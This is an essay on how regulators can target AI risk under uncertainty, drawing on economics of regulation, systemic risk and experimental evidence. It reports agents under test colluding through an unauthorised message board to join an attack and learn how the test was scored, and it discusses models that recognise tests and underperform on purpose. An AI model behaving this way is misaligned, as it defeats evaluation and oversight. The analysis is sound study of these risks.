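The EU's timetable looks fairly sensible under this model, because its duties for general-purpose developers already apply, while most duties for high-risk uses are still to come. A state that regulated only the companies using AI in hiring or medicine would run a greater risk of the problem the model describes, especially if its standard were below what the market already provides.

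### Menus that reveal a developer's risk

Targeting would be easier if developers told the regulator how risky their systems were. Fryer sees unequal information as the basic difficulty in regulation, since a regulator often cannot observe a company's real costs, motives or behaviour, and the company can exploit this. A standard remedy in the economics of regulation is to offer companies a menu of contracts, designed so that a company's choice reveals its risk.

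In one example, a developer can choose between two contracts. Under the first, it faces no audits but pays $100 million if its system causes a serious accident. Under the second, it pays $5 million for audits and only $10 million if such an accident occurs.

| Chance of an accident | Expected cost without audits | Expected cost with audits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $5.1 million | No audits |
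| 10% | $10 million | $6 million | Audits |

Riskier developers choose the audits because they expect to pay less that way. The regulator can therefore offer every developer the same menu and still target scrutiny at the riskier ones, without knowing in advance which systems are dangerous.

The menu fails if a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. A developer with only $30 million to lose and a 10 per cent chance of an accident would expect to pay $3 million under the first contract, so it would choose that contract and avoid the audits. AI accidents could easily do more damage than any company could pay for, so regulators would probably have to require insurance or set minimum precautions for everyone.

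Menus also reveal only what companies already know. Companies may know how often their safeguards fail, but they don't know whether a flaw-finding tool will help attackers more than defenders.

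## When the risks of several systems do not add up

An attacker may be able to use several AI systems, and the total danger may then be more or less than the sum of the dangers each would pose alone. Such risks are *non-additive*, and toxicologists face the same problem with mixtures of chemicals. How the risks combine can determine whether a regulator should spread its effort evenly or concentrate it.

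### Adding, choosing and combining

Suppose two AI systems each have one unit of hazardous capability, and the regulator can remove only one unit in total. It can disable the capability in one system or halve it in both. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts that remain in the two systems.

If different people misuse the two systems for separate frauds, the total harm is $a + b$. If a single attacker picks the better system for one job, the harm is only the larger of $a$ and $b$. If an attack needs both systems, the harm might be $a \times b$. This last case could apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's hypothetical developer, which has one model that can act on its own and another with knowledge of biology.

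| Harm depends on | Harm left after disabling one system | Harm left after halving both |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 1 | 1 |
| The larger | 1 | 0.5 |
| The product | 0 | 0.25 |

If the harms from two systems add up, the choice between uniform and targeted requirements makes no difference. If the attacker picks the best tool, disabling one system achieves nothing, because the attacker can still use the other at full strength. If the attack needs both systems, disabling either one prevents it. Targeting usually requires the regulator to know which system is more dangerous, but in this last case it only needs to know that both are necessary.

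The regulator may not know that either. Suppose it thinks there is a probability $q$ that an attack needs both systems, and that otherwise only the larger capability counts. Disabling one system leaves an expected harm of $1-q$. Halving both leaves

$$0.25q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 - 0.25q.$$

Targeting is better if $q$ is above 2/3. A regulator that wanted to avoid the worst outcome would halve both, whatever its estimate of $q$, because the remaining harm would then be at most 0.5, compared with 1 under targeting.

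The threshold is higher if the regulator can do less. If it can remove only $r$ units in total, where $r$ is at most 1, targeting is better when

$$q > \frac{2}{2+r}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the regulator must be 91 per cent sure that the attack needs both systems before targeting one is the better choice. If the attack does need both, cutting one capability by a fifth reduces the product of the two capabilities to 0.8, while cutting both by a tenth reduces it to 0.81, so targeting gains almost nothing. If the attacker can use either system, targeting one wastes the whole effort. The argument for concentrating on one necessary system is therefore strongest when the regulator can come close to disabling it.

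These results depend on whether harm is *convex*, meaning that the harm at a point midway between two settings is never more than the average of the harm at those settings. Let $x$ be the amount the regulator removes from one system, so that it removes $1-x$ from the other, and let $H(x)$ be the harm that remains. The two systems are alike, so $H(x) = H(1-x)$. If $H$ is convex,

$$H(\tfrac{1}{2}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}H(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(1-x) = H(x),$$

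and no uneven split does better than an even one. The larger of two numbers is convex in this sense. The product is $x(1-x)$, which curves the other way and is highest at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the even split is the worst choice available. Convex harm is the same thing as concave welfare, so the product case breaks the assumption on which Ng's theory of the third best relies.

Equal treatment can also mean different things when the systems differ. Suppose one system has a hazardous capability of 1 and the other 0.5, and an attacker will use the more dangerous one. If a regulator removes 0.5 from each, the attacker still has a system with 0.5. Removing 0.75 from the more dangerous system and 0.25 from the other is the same total reduction, but it leaves the attacker with only 0.25. An attacker's ability to choose between systems is therefore a reason to set a common limit on the remaining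 danger, which requires a larger reduction in the more dangerous system.

The effect of a third system that the regulator cannot control, such as a model that anyone can download, also depends on which systems the attack needs. If the attacker needs only the best system and the downloadable model has a capability of 1, both policies fail because the attacker will use that model. If the attack needs all three systems, disabling either regulated system still prevents it.

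### Judging systems one at a time

A regulator may want to know a system's *marginal* risk, the amount by which total harm would fall if that system disappeared. The two systems above have the following marginal risks before the regulator acts.

| Harm depends on | Total harm | Fall if one system disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 2 | 1 |
| The larger | 1 | 0 |
| The product | 1 | 1 |

The marginal risks of several systems sum to the total risk only when their harms are additive. If an attacker can use either of two systems, each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would make no difference, and a regulator that accepted both claims would leave all the harm in place. If the attack needs both systems, withdrawing either would prevent all the harm, so each system's marginal risk equals the whole harm and a charge on marginal risk would collect twice the damage.

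The same problem can develop over time. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn against judging a new model only by comparison with models already available, because each release can then be slightly more dangerous than the last and still look acceptable. If every new model may be 10 per cent more dangerous than its predecessor, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that set the original standard. They would also compare models with what people can do without AI, for instance by searching the internet, a baseline that does not rise with every release.

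Raman and colleagues worry most about models that anyone can download. If the comparison proves too generous, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people hold.

### Systems that fail together

Risks can also fail to add up because of an unintended feature of the systems' design. *Correlated failure* occurs when several systems fail together from a shared cause, such as the same faulty safeguard.

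Suppose each of ten systems has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, all ten will almost never fail together. If all ten rely on the same safeguard and fail whenever it does, they fail together one year in ten. In an intermediate case, a shared flaw has a 2 per cent chance of making all ten fail together, and other failures are independent.

| | Independent | Small shared flaw | Fully linked |
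|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 65% | 58% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2% | 10% |

The three cases have the same average number of failures, so someone who looked only at that average would think them equally safe. The small shared flaw accounts for only a fifth of each system's risk, yet it makes the failure of all ten about 200 million times as likely as it would be if the systems failed independently. Almost all of the risk that every system fails at once therefore comes from a shared flaw.

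Linking systems can lower or raise the expected damage, depending on how damage grows with the number of failures. If the danger is model theft, one theft may do most of the damage, since the thief can make more copies. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of a theft. The chance of at least one theft is 10 per cent if they share the same defences and all fail together, but 65 per cent if their defences fail independently. Linking is worse if hospitals in a region depend on the systems, because patients can go elsewhere when one system is down but not when all of them are. If ten systems each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and the damage is the square of the number of failures, the average damage is 1.9 when the systems are independent and 10 when they are fully linked.

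The 65 per cent figure comes from a formula that also appears in work on AI safety. If $n$ systems each have an independent probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this a naive model, partly because a developer that catches a system attempting something disastrous will tighten its controls or withdraw similar systems, making later attempts less likely to succeed. The formula can therefore overstate the risk when failures happen one at a time.

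Simultaneous failures remove that protection because the developer has no time to react. If ten failures are spread over a year, the developer has nine chances to learn from an earlier one, but it has none if all ten happen on the same morning. The table leaves out this harm from correlation.

### The regulator's dilemma in banking

Financial regulators have a similar problem. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of asset is less likely to fail. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, a shock that ruins one is likely to ruin the rest. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models this conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the system.

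To see how the conflict arises, suppose two banks can invest in two assets whose losses are unrelated. Each asset has an 8 per cent chance of a moderate loss, which would ruin a bank that holds only that asset. A bank with half its money in each asset would survive a moderate loss in one, but not losses in both. Each asset also has a 2 per cent chance of a severe loss, which would ruin a bank with even half its money in that asset.

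| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank would choose to diversify, and a regulator that inspected banks one at a time would approve, because diversifying more than halves each bank's risk. But it also makes it more than four times as likely that both banks will fail. On these figures, diversification leaves the economy worse off if the failure of both banks does more than five times as much damage as the failure of one. This is quite possible, because an economy can usually absorb a single failure but struggles with several at once.

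Severe losses drive the result, even if they are uncommon. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* (Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez, 2013) found that, in a model of financial networks, diversification became harmful once about 2 per cent of shocks came from a distribution in which extreme losses are relatively frequent.

Beale and colleagues found that, in their models, the expected cost of multiple bank failures depends largely on how exposed the banks are to risk and how much they differ from each other. A regulator can estimate both from the holdings of individual banks. The researchers suggest the regulator could encourage banks to diversify in different ways, which might make the system more stable or reduce the extra capital banks need to hold.

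Applying this to AI is an inference, since their models contain only banks. If ten developers each adopt the best safeguard on the market, each becomes safer, but all ten could fail together because they depend on one product. A regulator might accept a slightly worse safeguard at some developers for the sake of variety. It would have to be fairly sure that simultaneous failure was the main danger, because the customers of those developers would face a higher risk even in years without one.

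### Relying on the same algorithm

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The term compares them to farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease. The usual worry is about such shocks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also lead to worse decisions without a shock.

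In one model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own interviewers or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used interviewers.

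For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 6 and 0 to either firm. Interviewers rank the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise put them in a random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 51.3 per cent of the time and is otherwise random. If both firms interview, their hires are worth 13.42 in total on average. Each firm can do better by switching to the algorithm, but when both switch, the total falls to 13.40.

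The total falls because the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up from the ranking the first firm already used. A separate ranking would have added new information about the remaining candidates. But the loss in this example is only about 0.1 per cent, and an algorithm that was right 52 per cent of the time would have eliminated it.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a more general version of the model (this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper). They show that if every firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the best possible total is at most twice the total the firms achieve, for any number of firms and sources.

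The proof compares the firms' actual hires with their hires in the best possible arrangement. If rivals who chose earlier took at least half the value of those ideal hires, that value is already part of the actual total. Otherwise, at least half was still available when the firms' turns came. They could have obtained that much by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement, so if none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing about as well.

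The limit holds only if every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens if sources can be systematically wrong, and disappears if there is no restriction on how they can be wrong. It therefore offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about AI safety, who fears that a shared safeguard will have a systematic blind spot. A factor of two would also be a poor guarantee against a very large disaster.

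### How much variety helps

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that people have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They write mostly about hiring, and not all their arguments apply to AI safety.

One argument is that a shared hiring algorithm does not leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people miss out however firms rank them, and a candidate whom one firm narrowly rejects may be the next firm's first choice. No similar constraint guarantees that some safeguards will work, so a flaw shared by ten copies of a filter can let an attacker past all of them.

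Hedden and Raghavan's doubts about independence are more relevant. Models that favour variety are usually built on the assumption that different decision-makers make unrelated mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible because people share a culture and the same biases, while algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Developers of language models also train on much of the same public text, so filters and monitors built from different companies' models could well miss the same things. Variety would then help less than the column for independent failures suggests. It would still help if it removed some of the shared flaws, but a regulator shouldn't assume that different brands of safeguard fail independently.

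Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can include the variety that separate systems would provide. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates whose quality they could estimate only roughly. The results were worst when every firm used the same single estimate, better when each used its own, and best when every firm used the average of all the separate estimates, because each decision then drew on all the available information.

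A safety regulator could copy this by having every developer run ten different filters and block a request if any of them flagged it. A dangerous request would then get through only if all ten missed it, but there would be more false alarms. If the filters' mistakes were independent and each wrongly blocked 2 per cent of harmless requests, the ten together would block about 18 per cent. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining many algorithms may be too expensive, since somebody has to gather the data and build each one.

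They do see a clear advantage in a shared algorithm, since discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one ranking determines every outcome. The same is probably true of safeguards. Outside experts could spend a year on one filter instead of five weeks on each of ten, and a single repair would protect everyone.

### A common standard without a common safeguard

Developers can meet a uniform requirement with different safeguards, which can reduce the danger of shared flaws. For example, a regulator can require every developer to keep its model from giving a certain kind of dangerous help, and judge this by whether a team of experts can obtain that help within 200 hours. One developer might meet the standard by filtering its training data, another by monitoring conversations, and another by checking who its customers are. Requiring all of them to install the same monitor would be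 just as uniform but much more likely to produce a correlated failure.

This is a good reply, but developers may end up with similar safeguards anyway. Small companies may all buy from the cheapest supplier, and all developers may design their safeguards to pass the official test. If the test omits a certain kind of attack, even very different safeguards could all be weak against it. Testers could reduce this risk by changing the test regularly and keeping part of it secret.

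Some uniform duties create no shared weakness. A duty to report accidents does not make systems more alike, and it is especially useful when they are already alike. If one of ten developers finds a flaw in a filter that all of them use and reports it promptly, the other nine can repair theirs. Reporting won't help if an attacker strikes all ten on the first day.

A regulator could ask developers to disclose which outside safeguards and monitoring services they depend on. If eight of ten developers relied on one supplier, the regulator could see that without knowing which capabilities worsen which hazards. Beale and colleagues propose that banking regulators measure how similar banks' holdings are, and a list of suppliers would be a rough equivalent.

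Correlation also matters inside a single company. If a developer's filter misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions and its monitor misses 10 per cent of what gets past the filter, together they miss only 1 per cent. But a monitor trained on the same examples as the filter may miss nearly everything the filter misses, and so add little. OpenAI's filter and its monitoring both fell short in the incidents it reviewed in September 2026. That is a reason to test the layers together, though it doesn't establish a common cause.

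### Groups of agents

The systems in the examples so far have had no contact with one another. AI *agents*, which act on their own over a period of time, can exchange messages, trade and respond to one another's actions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers risks that emerge only from such interaction and that nobody could predict by examining each agent alone.

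One of their scenarios is an electricity network in which AI agents buy and sell power. The agents might all react to prices in the same way, causing violent price swings, or they might learn to keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. Suppose that 10,000 households have battery agents that each draw 5 kilowatts to charge when the electricity price falls below a certain level. If they all use the same level, a small drop below it adds 50 megawatts of demand at once. Each agent is doing what its owner wants, and testing any one of them would reveal no fault.

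Here a uniform rule could make matters worse if it set the price at which every battery should charge. A rule requiring each agent to wait a random interval before charging would also be uniform, but it would spread out the demand. Darius and colleagues offer scenarios rather than measurements, so a regulator can use their work to decide what to look for but not to estimate how likely these events are.

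Models that interact can also have abilities as a group that none of them has alone. Raman and colleagues recommend testing how models interact, because tests of individual models may understate the danger. They cite research in which a group of freely available models did better at various tasks than single models trained specially for those tasks. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) finds that people can also misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

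Clymer and colleagues propose that developers first ask whether any small part of a collection of AI systems, such as one agent and its monitor, could cause a disaster by itself, and then ask what the parts could do together. One way to answer the second question is to measure how the quality of a group's work changes as the number of agents rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If 1,000 agents do hardly better than 10, tests of small groups may be enough.

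They admit that large joint tests are difficult, because testing thousands of systems at once may be impractical and the systems might deliberately underperform. Joint testing would be even harder for a regulator, which would have to test competing developers' products together. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The regulator would probably have to choose the combinations that people already use or that seem most dangerous, which requires some of the knowledge that uniform testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

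The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can happen when a developer wrongly assumes that its agents are separate. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents, which were being tested on their hacking abilities, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

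The figure of 700 alone is not enough to show whether the agents influenced each other. If each agent had a 58 per cent chance of joining such an attack on its own, about 700 of the 1,200 would have joined without exchanging any messages. Five separate trials with one agent would then have had a 99 per cent chance of exposing the problem. But if most of the agents joined only because others already had, trials with one agent might never have exposed it. The volume of messages makes some influence likely, and only a test with many agents in contact could have measured it.

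## How much is known about capabilities and hazards, and how to learn more

Joint tests of agents are one way for a regulator to measure what it would otherwise have to guess. Researchers have already run experiments on particular hazards, and the results suggest that regulators lack information about some capabilities but not others.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most careful evidence concerns biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to spend eight weeks on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers,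 the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

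This is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It would therefore miss a doubling 64 per cent of the time, and if AI had no effect, it would find no significant difference about 95 per cent of the time. A regulator who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and who learned only that the trial found no significant difference, should still think a doubling 40 per cent likely.

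Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

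Although that figure is above three-quarters, it doesn't show that a full restriction is worthwhile. The three-quarters threshold applies to the probability that restricting the help would reduce harm overall, which also depends on what vaccine researchers would lose.

The trial may also understate what newer models can do. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

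### Finding software flaws

Much of the direct evidence on cyberattacks comes from simulations. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for cyber skills. Such tests can show that a model would be useful to an attacker, but they don't measure how the same skills could help defenders, which can determine whether the capability is a complement or a substitute.

Suppose that attackers and defenders each take 300 days on average to find a given flaw, with the same chance of finding it on any day, and that defenders then need 30 days to repair it. If $T$ is the average search time and $R$ the repair time, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is

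$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-R/T}.$$

A new tool could change that chance in several ways.

| Situation | Chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair |
|---|---|
| No tool | 55% |
| Both sides search ten times as fast | 82% |
| Both sides search ten times as fast, and repairs are ten times as fast | 55% |
| Both sides search ten times as fast, but defenders get the tool 60 days earlier | 30% |

The tool gives attackers and defenders the same skill in every row. It worsens the hazard if repairs stay slow and reduces it if defenders get a long enough head start. A simulated attack doesn't measure how fast repairs are made or the order in which people get the tool.

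### Why the links are hard to establish

Hong and colleagues gave participants whole models, so we cannot tell from the trial how much each capability contributed. The danger of one capability also depends on the others. Good instructions for producing a virus are of little use to someone who has the wrong DNA sequence, but they become more dangerous once the model can correct the sequence. A regulator that measured the effect of instructions in one model therefore could not assume the same effect in another.

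Success on a test may not carry over to the real world. The best models outperform experts on written biology tests, and experts and skilled forecasters expected AI to raise the share of novices completing a trial's core tasks from 12 to 27 per cent. The trial found no such increase. Carrying out an attack is harder than completing those tasks, because the attacker also has to obtain materials and avoid the police.

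A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose it does something dangerous in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers would see this in 0.5 per cent of trials. They would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in 60 trials, compared with 5 per cent if the model could not recognise tests.

### Tracing the path to harm

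Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. The nuclear and aerospace industries use this method.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why standard probabilistic risk assessment fits AI badly. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. A new release or further training can change how the system behaves, and it may fail in ways nobody had listed. Wisakanto and colleagues propose that assessors start from what a system can do, trace the paths from there to harm, and write down every assumption. Assessors would place likelihood and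 severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of claiming exact probabilities.

Broad bands soon add up to great uncertainty. Suppose that a biological attack in a given year requires four things to happen:

- A group tries to make a pathogen (1 to 10 per cent).
- It obtains a workable design (10 to 100 per cent).
- It produces the pathogen successfully (1 to 10 per cent).
- It avoids being caught (10 to 100 per cent).

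If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of an attack is anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. A regulator could still estimate the proportion by which AI raises that chance. If AI makes production 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, an attack becomes 40 per cent more likely, wherever in that range the original chance lies.

The regulator can therefore know that a capability helps attackers without knowing how likely an attack is. To work out the overall effect, it also needs absolute numbers, because the same capability can save lives on balance when the original danger is small and cause deaths when it is large. Suppose a capability increases deaths from attacks by 40 per cent but also speeds up vaccines, saving 500 people a year from natural outbreaks. If attacks would otherwise kill 1,000 people a year on average, the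 capability causes 400 more deaths from attacks and saves 100 lives on balance. If attacks would otherwise kill 10,000 people a year, it causes 4,000 more deaths from attacks, or 3,500 on balance.

### Where the sign is known

A few products, such as apps that make fake nudes, clearly worsen hazards, but biology is less certain. Detailed laboratory help for an anonymous novice who wants to make a dangerous virus very probably worsens the hazard, but regulators don't know by how much, especially for current models. If laboratory help is given to everyone, including vaccine researchers, whether it worsens or reduces the hazard overall depends on the sizes of effects that nobody has measured. In Ng's terms, this is informational scarcity, in which some departure from the uniform rule is reasonable, such as a restriction on anonymous users, for whom the evidence is clearest.

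Regulators don't know whether releasing flaw-finding tools to everyone at once increases or reduces hazards overall, or by how much. The same is true of letting large numbers of agents communicate, because researchers have so far offered more scenarios than measurements. These cases come closest to informational poverty, although regulators can still learn whether the evidence suggests an increase or a reduction.

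### How long information stays useful

A study's value depends on how long its answer stays true. In the earlier welfare formula with $d=10$, a regulator that does not know the sign and keeps the first-best rule loses 100 on average. If it becomes 90 per cent sure of the sign and makes the best correction, it loses 36. Suppose these are yearly losses and a study takes two years. Over ten years, the regulator loses 488 with the study (2 × 100 + 8 × 36) and 1,000 without it. But if new systems make the answer obsolete three years after the study begins, the regulator loses 236 with the study and 300 without it, so the study is worthwhile only if it costs less than 64.

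The novice trial ended in August 2025, and newer systems were available by the time the paper appeared the following February. A regulator would do better to repeat a smaller trial every few months than to wait for one definitive answer, provided each trial was large enough to detect an effect that matters.

Waiting for a study also means assuming that the hazard won't cause damage before the study is finished, or that any damage can be repaired. Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways of learning about AI that deal with this assumption differently.

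### Trying a system on a few people

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator that can learn about an AI system by letting a limited number of people use it. In this preprint one developer sells the system over two periods. The system may harm people who do not use it, and this harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears little or none of it and is at least as optimistic about it as the regulator. The best policy has two stages:

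1. The regulator compares the benefit of the system with the harm it expects, counting everyone. If the benefit is larger, it allows full release immediately. Otherwise it caps the number of users and treats the first period as a test.
2. The regulator and the developer both see the results of the test. The regulator then compares benefit and expected harm again, and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

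The test should be larger if its results will affect more people, and smaller if each test user does more harm. In the model, the best number of test users is

$$\mu_1=\kappa\,\min\left\{\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},\,1\right\}.$$

Here $N$ is the population and $\kappa$ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result. The chance of learning something from a smaller test is $(\mu_1/\kappa)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1. $\Lambda$ is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss from one more test user now.

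Suppose a system is worth $10 per period to each of a million users, and the harm it does to others is equally likely to be zero or $40 per user. A test on 10,000 people would reveal which.

| Policy | Expected gain over two periods |
|---|---|
| Forbid the system | $0 |
| Release it to everyone, then withdraw it if it proves harmful | −$5 million |
| Test it on 10,000 people first | $4.9 million |

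The test loses $100,000 on average, because the expected harm per test user is $20 and the benefit is only $10. It then leads to full release half the time, with a gain of $10 million.

Economists usually recommend a *corrective tax*, which charges the developer for harm to others. If the regulator collects it after the harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of harm at only 10 per cent expects to pay $4 per user and can charge $10, so it releases the system to everyone. The tax would work if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk.

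The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm that it expects. A charge of $20 per user would prevent the full release, but it also has to produce a test of the right size. Optimistic developers want larger tests because they expect good results. To correct for this, the regulator would have to tax each developer according to its beliefs, with lower taxes for pessimists, and developers would then pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate for all developers gives the right size only on average. (The advance charge happens to work in the example, since nobody learns more by testing on over 10,000 people.)

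With a cap on test users, the regulator does not need to know what developers believe. In the model, every developer wants at least as many test users as the regulator does, so all of them stop at the cap whatever their beliefs.

The policy depends on being able to withdraw the system. For releases that nobody can reverse, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Releasing a model that anyone can download is irreversible in this way. Even if the first release were capped at ten thousand test users, they could pass their copies to anyone, so the cap would not limit the eventual number of users.

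Small tests are also unlikely to detect rare but enormous harms. If one user in a million would try to make a pathogen, a random test group of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. If it did include one, a disaster could happen during the test.

The test would also miss some interactions that matter in second-best theory. The model contains no rival system, so it leaves out users who lose access and switch to something worse. A trial of a flaw-finding tool with 10,000 defenders would measure how many flaws they repair, but not what attackers would do once everyone had the tool. The test is therefore better suited to measuring direct harms than to finding unknown complements and substitutes.

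Guerreiro and colleagues treat Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of such a test. Regulators have more experience with *sandboxes*, in which companies test new products under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) finds little evidence on whether this has been good policy. Participating companies seem to benefit, but the evidence does not show whether regulation improves or whether anyone else gains. The record of financial sandboxes is also only a rough guide here, because they usually relax the rules for participants, while the test that Guerreiro and colleagues model restricts a product that would otherwise reach everyone.

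### A limit on development

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, start by assuming that nobody can undo research, just as people who have learnt to build a bomb do not forget how. In their model, the developer learns privately about the dangers as it does the research. The regulator does not know what the developer will discover, how fast, or whether it will discover anything.

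One approach is to look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn. Under one such policy, the developer pays a single fee at the start and may not develop beyond a fixed limit.

The developer can still stop before the limit if it gets bad news. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, so if it decides to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A charge that rose as the developer went further might make it stop when continuing was worthwhile.

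The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Suppose the developer thinks its technology is 60 per cent likely to be safe. Each unit of development earns it 1 if the technology is safe and loses it 1 if it is harmful. Society has the same gains and losses, but a harmful technology also does it extra damage equal to 0.01 times the square of the amount of development.

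| Units of development | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −20 |
| 200 | 40 | −120 |

The developer never wants to stop, although society does best if development stops at 25. New information may not help. In the worst case that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, each stretch without bad news makes the developer just confident enough to continue, and the damage to society can grow without bound. This could easily happen with rare disasters, because a developer will usually see none until it is too late.

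In this example, the formula sets the limit at 50 and the fee at 10. The limit is higher than 25, the best amount for society, because the regulator counts the fee as a gain that offsets extra risk. A regulator that cared much more about safety than revenue would set the limit close to 25.

The regulator can move the limit as it learns, but only in response to its own evidence. A developer's assurance that everything looks safe is not enough, since it might reflect weak optimism. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo report that a moving limit of this kind is the only robust policy that a regulator can carry out without committing in advance.

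This policy handles irreversible harm better than a test with a promise to withdraw, because it stops development before the riskiest stages, but it gives no protection if the disaster occurs below the limit. The regulator must also choose what to limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the size of the largest models as one measure of AI progress, but a fixed limit on training compute would permit more capability each year as methods improved.

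### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protections, secure ways for governments to share information, and government testing of new models. They also want governments to write definitions that officials can update quickly and to set voluntary standards for guarding models against theft.

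Winter and Bullock's argument for preparing early depends on lead times. If an agency needs three years to recruit and train people who can test advanced models, and a capability becomes dangerous two years after the first clear warning, a government that waits for the warning will be a year late. Winter and Bullock think the preparations would cost companies very little and that taxpayers would bear most of the expense. This seems plausible for whistleblower protection and hiring, but less so for mandatory testing before release, which could delay every new model.

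Like Lipsey, they would keep policy roughly where it is when nobody knows which way to change it, but they think a government should spend money to reduce that ignorance. Bullock (2026) accepts that people who are confident that strict regulation is worth its cost will find the approach too weak, and that libertarians may fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them.

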